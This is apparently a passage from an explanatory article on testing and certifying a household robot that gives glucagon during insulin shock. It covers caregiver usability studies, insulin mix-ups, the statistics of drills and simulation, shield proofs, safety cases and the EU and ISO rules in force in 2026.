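With the kit, people bent the needle, injected the liquid without the drug, or left part of the dose in the vial. With the pen, one person couldn't remove the cap and another injected through clothing. The makers then replaced the pen's confusing tube with a tear-open pouch, and 74 of 75 new participants used the pen correctly. The other participant lifted it within a second and a half, before the full dose had gone in.

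Some of the researchers worked for Xeris, which makes the pen and so had an interest in the result. But independent researchers have confirmed that the older kit is difficult to use. In *Assessing Parental Competence and Self-Ratings in Management of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, Eisenhofer, Neininger and colleagues (2023) asked 140 parents of children with type 1 diabetes in Germany to prepare a dummy dose and inject it into a sponge. At least 130 made a handling error, and 73 made one that experts rated as highly dangerous. The parents had rated their own skill at managing low blood sugar as very good, but when asked what they would do for an unconscious child, only two named all four steps: give glucagon, turn the child on one side, call the emergency number, and give sugar once the child is fully awake.

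A robot would easily remember the steps better than those parents did, but the better devices set a higher standard. How much higher is uncertain, because 74 successes in 75 attempts support a reliability of only about 94%. Valentine and colleagues put 15 people in each group, the minimum for this kind of study, and even if all 15 people in a group succeeded, that would support a reliability of only 82%. Such studies are designed to find recurring mistakes that a better design could prevent, which takes far fewer people than measuring a failure rate.

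To compare a robot with people fairly, the company should put both through the same drills. If people succeeded 94% of the time and the robot 99%, it would take roughly 210 drills with each to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. The right comparison also depends on the home, because a robot that is worse than a trained husband could still save a woman who lives alone.

### When helpers reached for the insulin

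Some helpers in these drills confused insulin with glucagon, the mistake described earlier. *Faster Use and Fewer Failures with Needle-Free Nasal Glucagon Versus Injectable Glucagon* (Yale, Dulude and colleagues, 2017) compared a nasal device with the older injection kit. *Lilly Acquires Locemia's Faster and Easier to Use Intranasal Glucagon* (Brown, 2015) had reported the results when the device's maker, Locemia, first presented them. Of 16 caregivers whom the patients had trained a week earlier, two gave a full dose with the kit and 15 with the nasal device. Two of the caregivers using the kit injected insulin instead, as did one of 15 untrained acquaintances.

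The glucagon was in a backpack with a vial of insulin and a syringe, which made confusion more likely. Brown had never heard of a helper doing this in a real emergency and said the drill's design may have been partly to blame. But patients and professionals do mix up injections. TCOYD's *Two endocrinologists with type 1 diabetes show low blood sugars* (2025) describes how an endocrinologist with type 1 diabetes confused two similar pens at bedtime and gave himself 35 units of fast-acting insulin instead of slow-acting insulin. His glucose fell from 126 to 47 mg/dL, and he needed the glucagon he had packed in his suitcase. AHRQ PSNet's *Unexpected hypoglycemia in a critically ill patient* (2011) describes a hospital patient who received insulin by mistake.

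Yale's team suggested that nasal glucagon might prevent confusion with insulin because people don't take insulin through the nose, The Hospitalist reported. Locking the insulin in a cupboard the robot can't open, as suggested earlier, would be a stronger safeguard and would require much less testing. An inspector would only have to check the lock, whereas with an insulin pen in the drawer, the company would need 2,995 drills without a mix-up to show that the robot picks the wrong drug less than once in 1,000 rescues.

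### A simpler device or a better helper

In these trials, changing the device helped far more than training the person. The pen raised the success rate from 31% to 88%. In the larger study, Valentine and colleagues found no pattern of differences between trained and untrained people, or between adults and teenagers. But almost everyone succeeded, so training had little room to make a difference. The training was also short, and the "untrained" people had time to study the instructions.

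Training matters more when the purpose of a device isn't obvious. In *How Intuitive Is the Administration of Pediatric Emergency Medication Devices for Parents?*, only 20% of parents worked out that a nasal device belonged in the nose. They carried out 84% of the later steps correctly, but only 17% got the whole procedure right. A robot can store the fact that the spray goes in the nose, so it should avoid this error, but it is more likely to struggle with the physical steps.

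Engineers should shorten an emergency task before they try to perfect the robot's policy for it. If a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the task 82% of the time. Removing five steps raises that to 90%, about the same gain as halving the error rate at every step. If a medicine spray had a handle shaped for the gripper and a label the camera could read, and was kept in a holder on the robot, the robot would not have to search for it, open a drawer or remove packaging. An injector pen designed for human hands may not be simple for a robot to use, although the robot could easily hold it in place for the full time.

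The robot can treat someone with glucagon only if there is a usable dose in the home. *Use of glucagon in severe hypoglycemia is scarce in most countries* (Pontiroli, Rizzo and Tagliabue, 2022) reports that the new ready-to-use versions have not increased the use of glucagon. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that 30 of their 140 families had no usable glucagon at home. If the same were true of the robot's customers, a robot that gave the spray perfectly could treat only 79% of them. Checking the expiry date every week would then improve reliability more than any change in how the robot handles the spray.

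### Searching a simulator for failures

Drills are too slow to cover every combination of rooms, lighting and patients, so engineers also need simulation. Kojima and colleagues list simulation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the robot fail, as the main ways to evaluate such robots before release. Testers can alter what the camera sees or give the robot a misleadingly worded order, and a program can automate the search for failures. It might start with a rescue that succeeds, then dim the light, move the spray and delay the patient's answer, keeping each change that brings the robot closer to failure.

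A failure found this way gives engineers something to fix, but it doesn't tell them how often it would happen in real homes. They can estimate this with importance sampling, which means simulating rare cases more often than they occur and then giving each one a smaller weight. The earlier training example, in which half the simulated days were emergencies, used the same idea. The estimated failure rate is:

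(1/n) ∑ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated cases, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the robot fails in case xᵢ and 0 if it succeeds. p is the real probability of that kind of case, and q is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose the spray rolls under the bed in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, and the robot fails in 20% of those cases and never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is then 1 in 5,000, and engineers who ran 1,000 ordinary simulations would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures at all. If they instead put the spray under the bed in 500 of the 1,000 runs, they would see about 100 failures. To correct for how often they put it there, they weight each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, which is 1 in 5,000. Ordinary simulation would need over 600,000 runs to be as precise.

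The weights can also be wrong. If sprays actually roll under the bed in one emergency in 100, the true failure rate is 1 in 500, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. Engineers would need data from real homes, which the robot's weekly checks could supply. The method is also weak at estimating failures that nobody anticipated. A single failure among the 500 ordinary runs would have a weight of almost 2 and would raise the estimate elevenfold.

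Better sampling can't fix gaps in the simulator, so engineers should repeat a sample of the simulated cases as drills, including some where the simulated robot succeeded, and check that the results agree.

### What a proof can cover

Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program, such as a shield, cannot make a certain error. Suppose the shield uses four yes-or-no facts: whether the person responds, whether they can swallow, whether the robot has called for help and whether a minute has passed. If the robot can pair any of four gripper actions with either of two speaker actions, there are 16 × 8, or 128, combinations of facts and actions. A short program can check them all and confirm that the shield never allows a forbidden one. For larger programs, engineers can use mathematical proofs that cover every case without listing them.

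Within its limits, this is better evidence than any number of drills, because it leaves no combination untested. But a shield depends on what the robot perceives, so engineers still need drills to measure how often the robot gets the four facts wrong.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For the robot, part of it might look like this:

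| Claim | Main evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It notices the emergency | Unannounced drills and shadow mode | Signs that actors can't imitate |
| It chooses the right action | Doctors' review and a search for failures in simulation | A situation nobody listed |
| It never gives insulin to an unresponsive person | Proof about the shield, and a locked cupboard | Somebody leaves a pen on the table |
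| It gives the glucagon correctly | Drills with mannequins | A seizure or vomiting |
| It calls for help in time | Test calls agreed with the ambulance service | A power cut or network failure |

Dividing the problem this way doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. If a failure in any of the five parts counts as a failure of the rescue, the overall failure rate is at most the sum of the five rates. To claim a 99% success rate overall, the company could allow each part a failure rate of 0.2%. Showing this for one part at 95% confidence takes 1,497 trials without a failure. But five such claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, guarantee only 75% confidence that all five are right. To restore 95%, the company needs 99% confidence in each, or 2,301 trials per part without a failure.

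Testing each part of the response separately can make it practical to run many trials. A robot can practise taking the spray from its holder 2,301 times over a few nights, with nobody in the room. But separate tests can miss failures in how the parts work together. For example, the robot might notice the emergency and grip the spray, but have parked where it can't reach the bed. Full drills are still necessary to find such failures.

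The company can also narrow its claim. If it promises treatment only in the bedroom and living room, and only while the weekly check shows a usable spray, the 72 situations drop to 12, and running 299 drills in each would take about 1,200 hours. In other situations the robot would still call for help and do what it safely could, but the company wouldn't claim 99%.

Because the company writes its own safety case, an outside assessor should try to refute it, for example by choosing drills that the engineers haven't seen. The company should also sell only a few robots at first. A hundred homes where someone recently had a severe episode would have about 46 episodes a year. If the robot failed in 10% of them, the company would be almost certain to see a failure within the year, but if it failed in 1%, the chance would be only 37%. A small release can therefore reveal a high failure rate quickly,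 but it can't confirm that the rate is as low as the company claims.

### Standards and law in late 2026

There is no general rule for how often a household robot must succeed in treating insulin shock. The main safety standard for such robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. In June 2026 its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition deals with physical contact between robots and people, but ISO does not intend it to cover medical applications. A company could therefore follow it for the robot's arm and wheels, but would need other rules for giving glucagon.

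Those other rules cover medical devices, and whether they apply depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a robot sold to treat insulin shock would be a medical device, while one sold to fetch drinks and fold laundry normally would not. A device that delivers a drug usually needs approval from an independent body before sale. American law also relies on intended use. This gives companies a reason to rule out emergency treatment in the manual and ban the robot from handling medicine, even though such a ban could do harm.

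As a machine, the robot also falls under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. A shield with fixed rules would fall outside that category, which is one more reason to keep it simple. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists the draft of ISO 13482 under both the old directive and the new regulation, but doesn't mark it as harmonised with either. Companies that follow a harmonised standard gain a legal presumption that they meet the requirements it covers.

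The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates, which include many medical devices. A company that sold its robot in late 2026 would not yet have to meet these duties.

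The company could still have to pay for harm the robot caused. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after that date. An injured person has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, so the company has a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to keep records of its drills.
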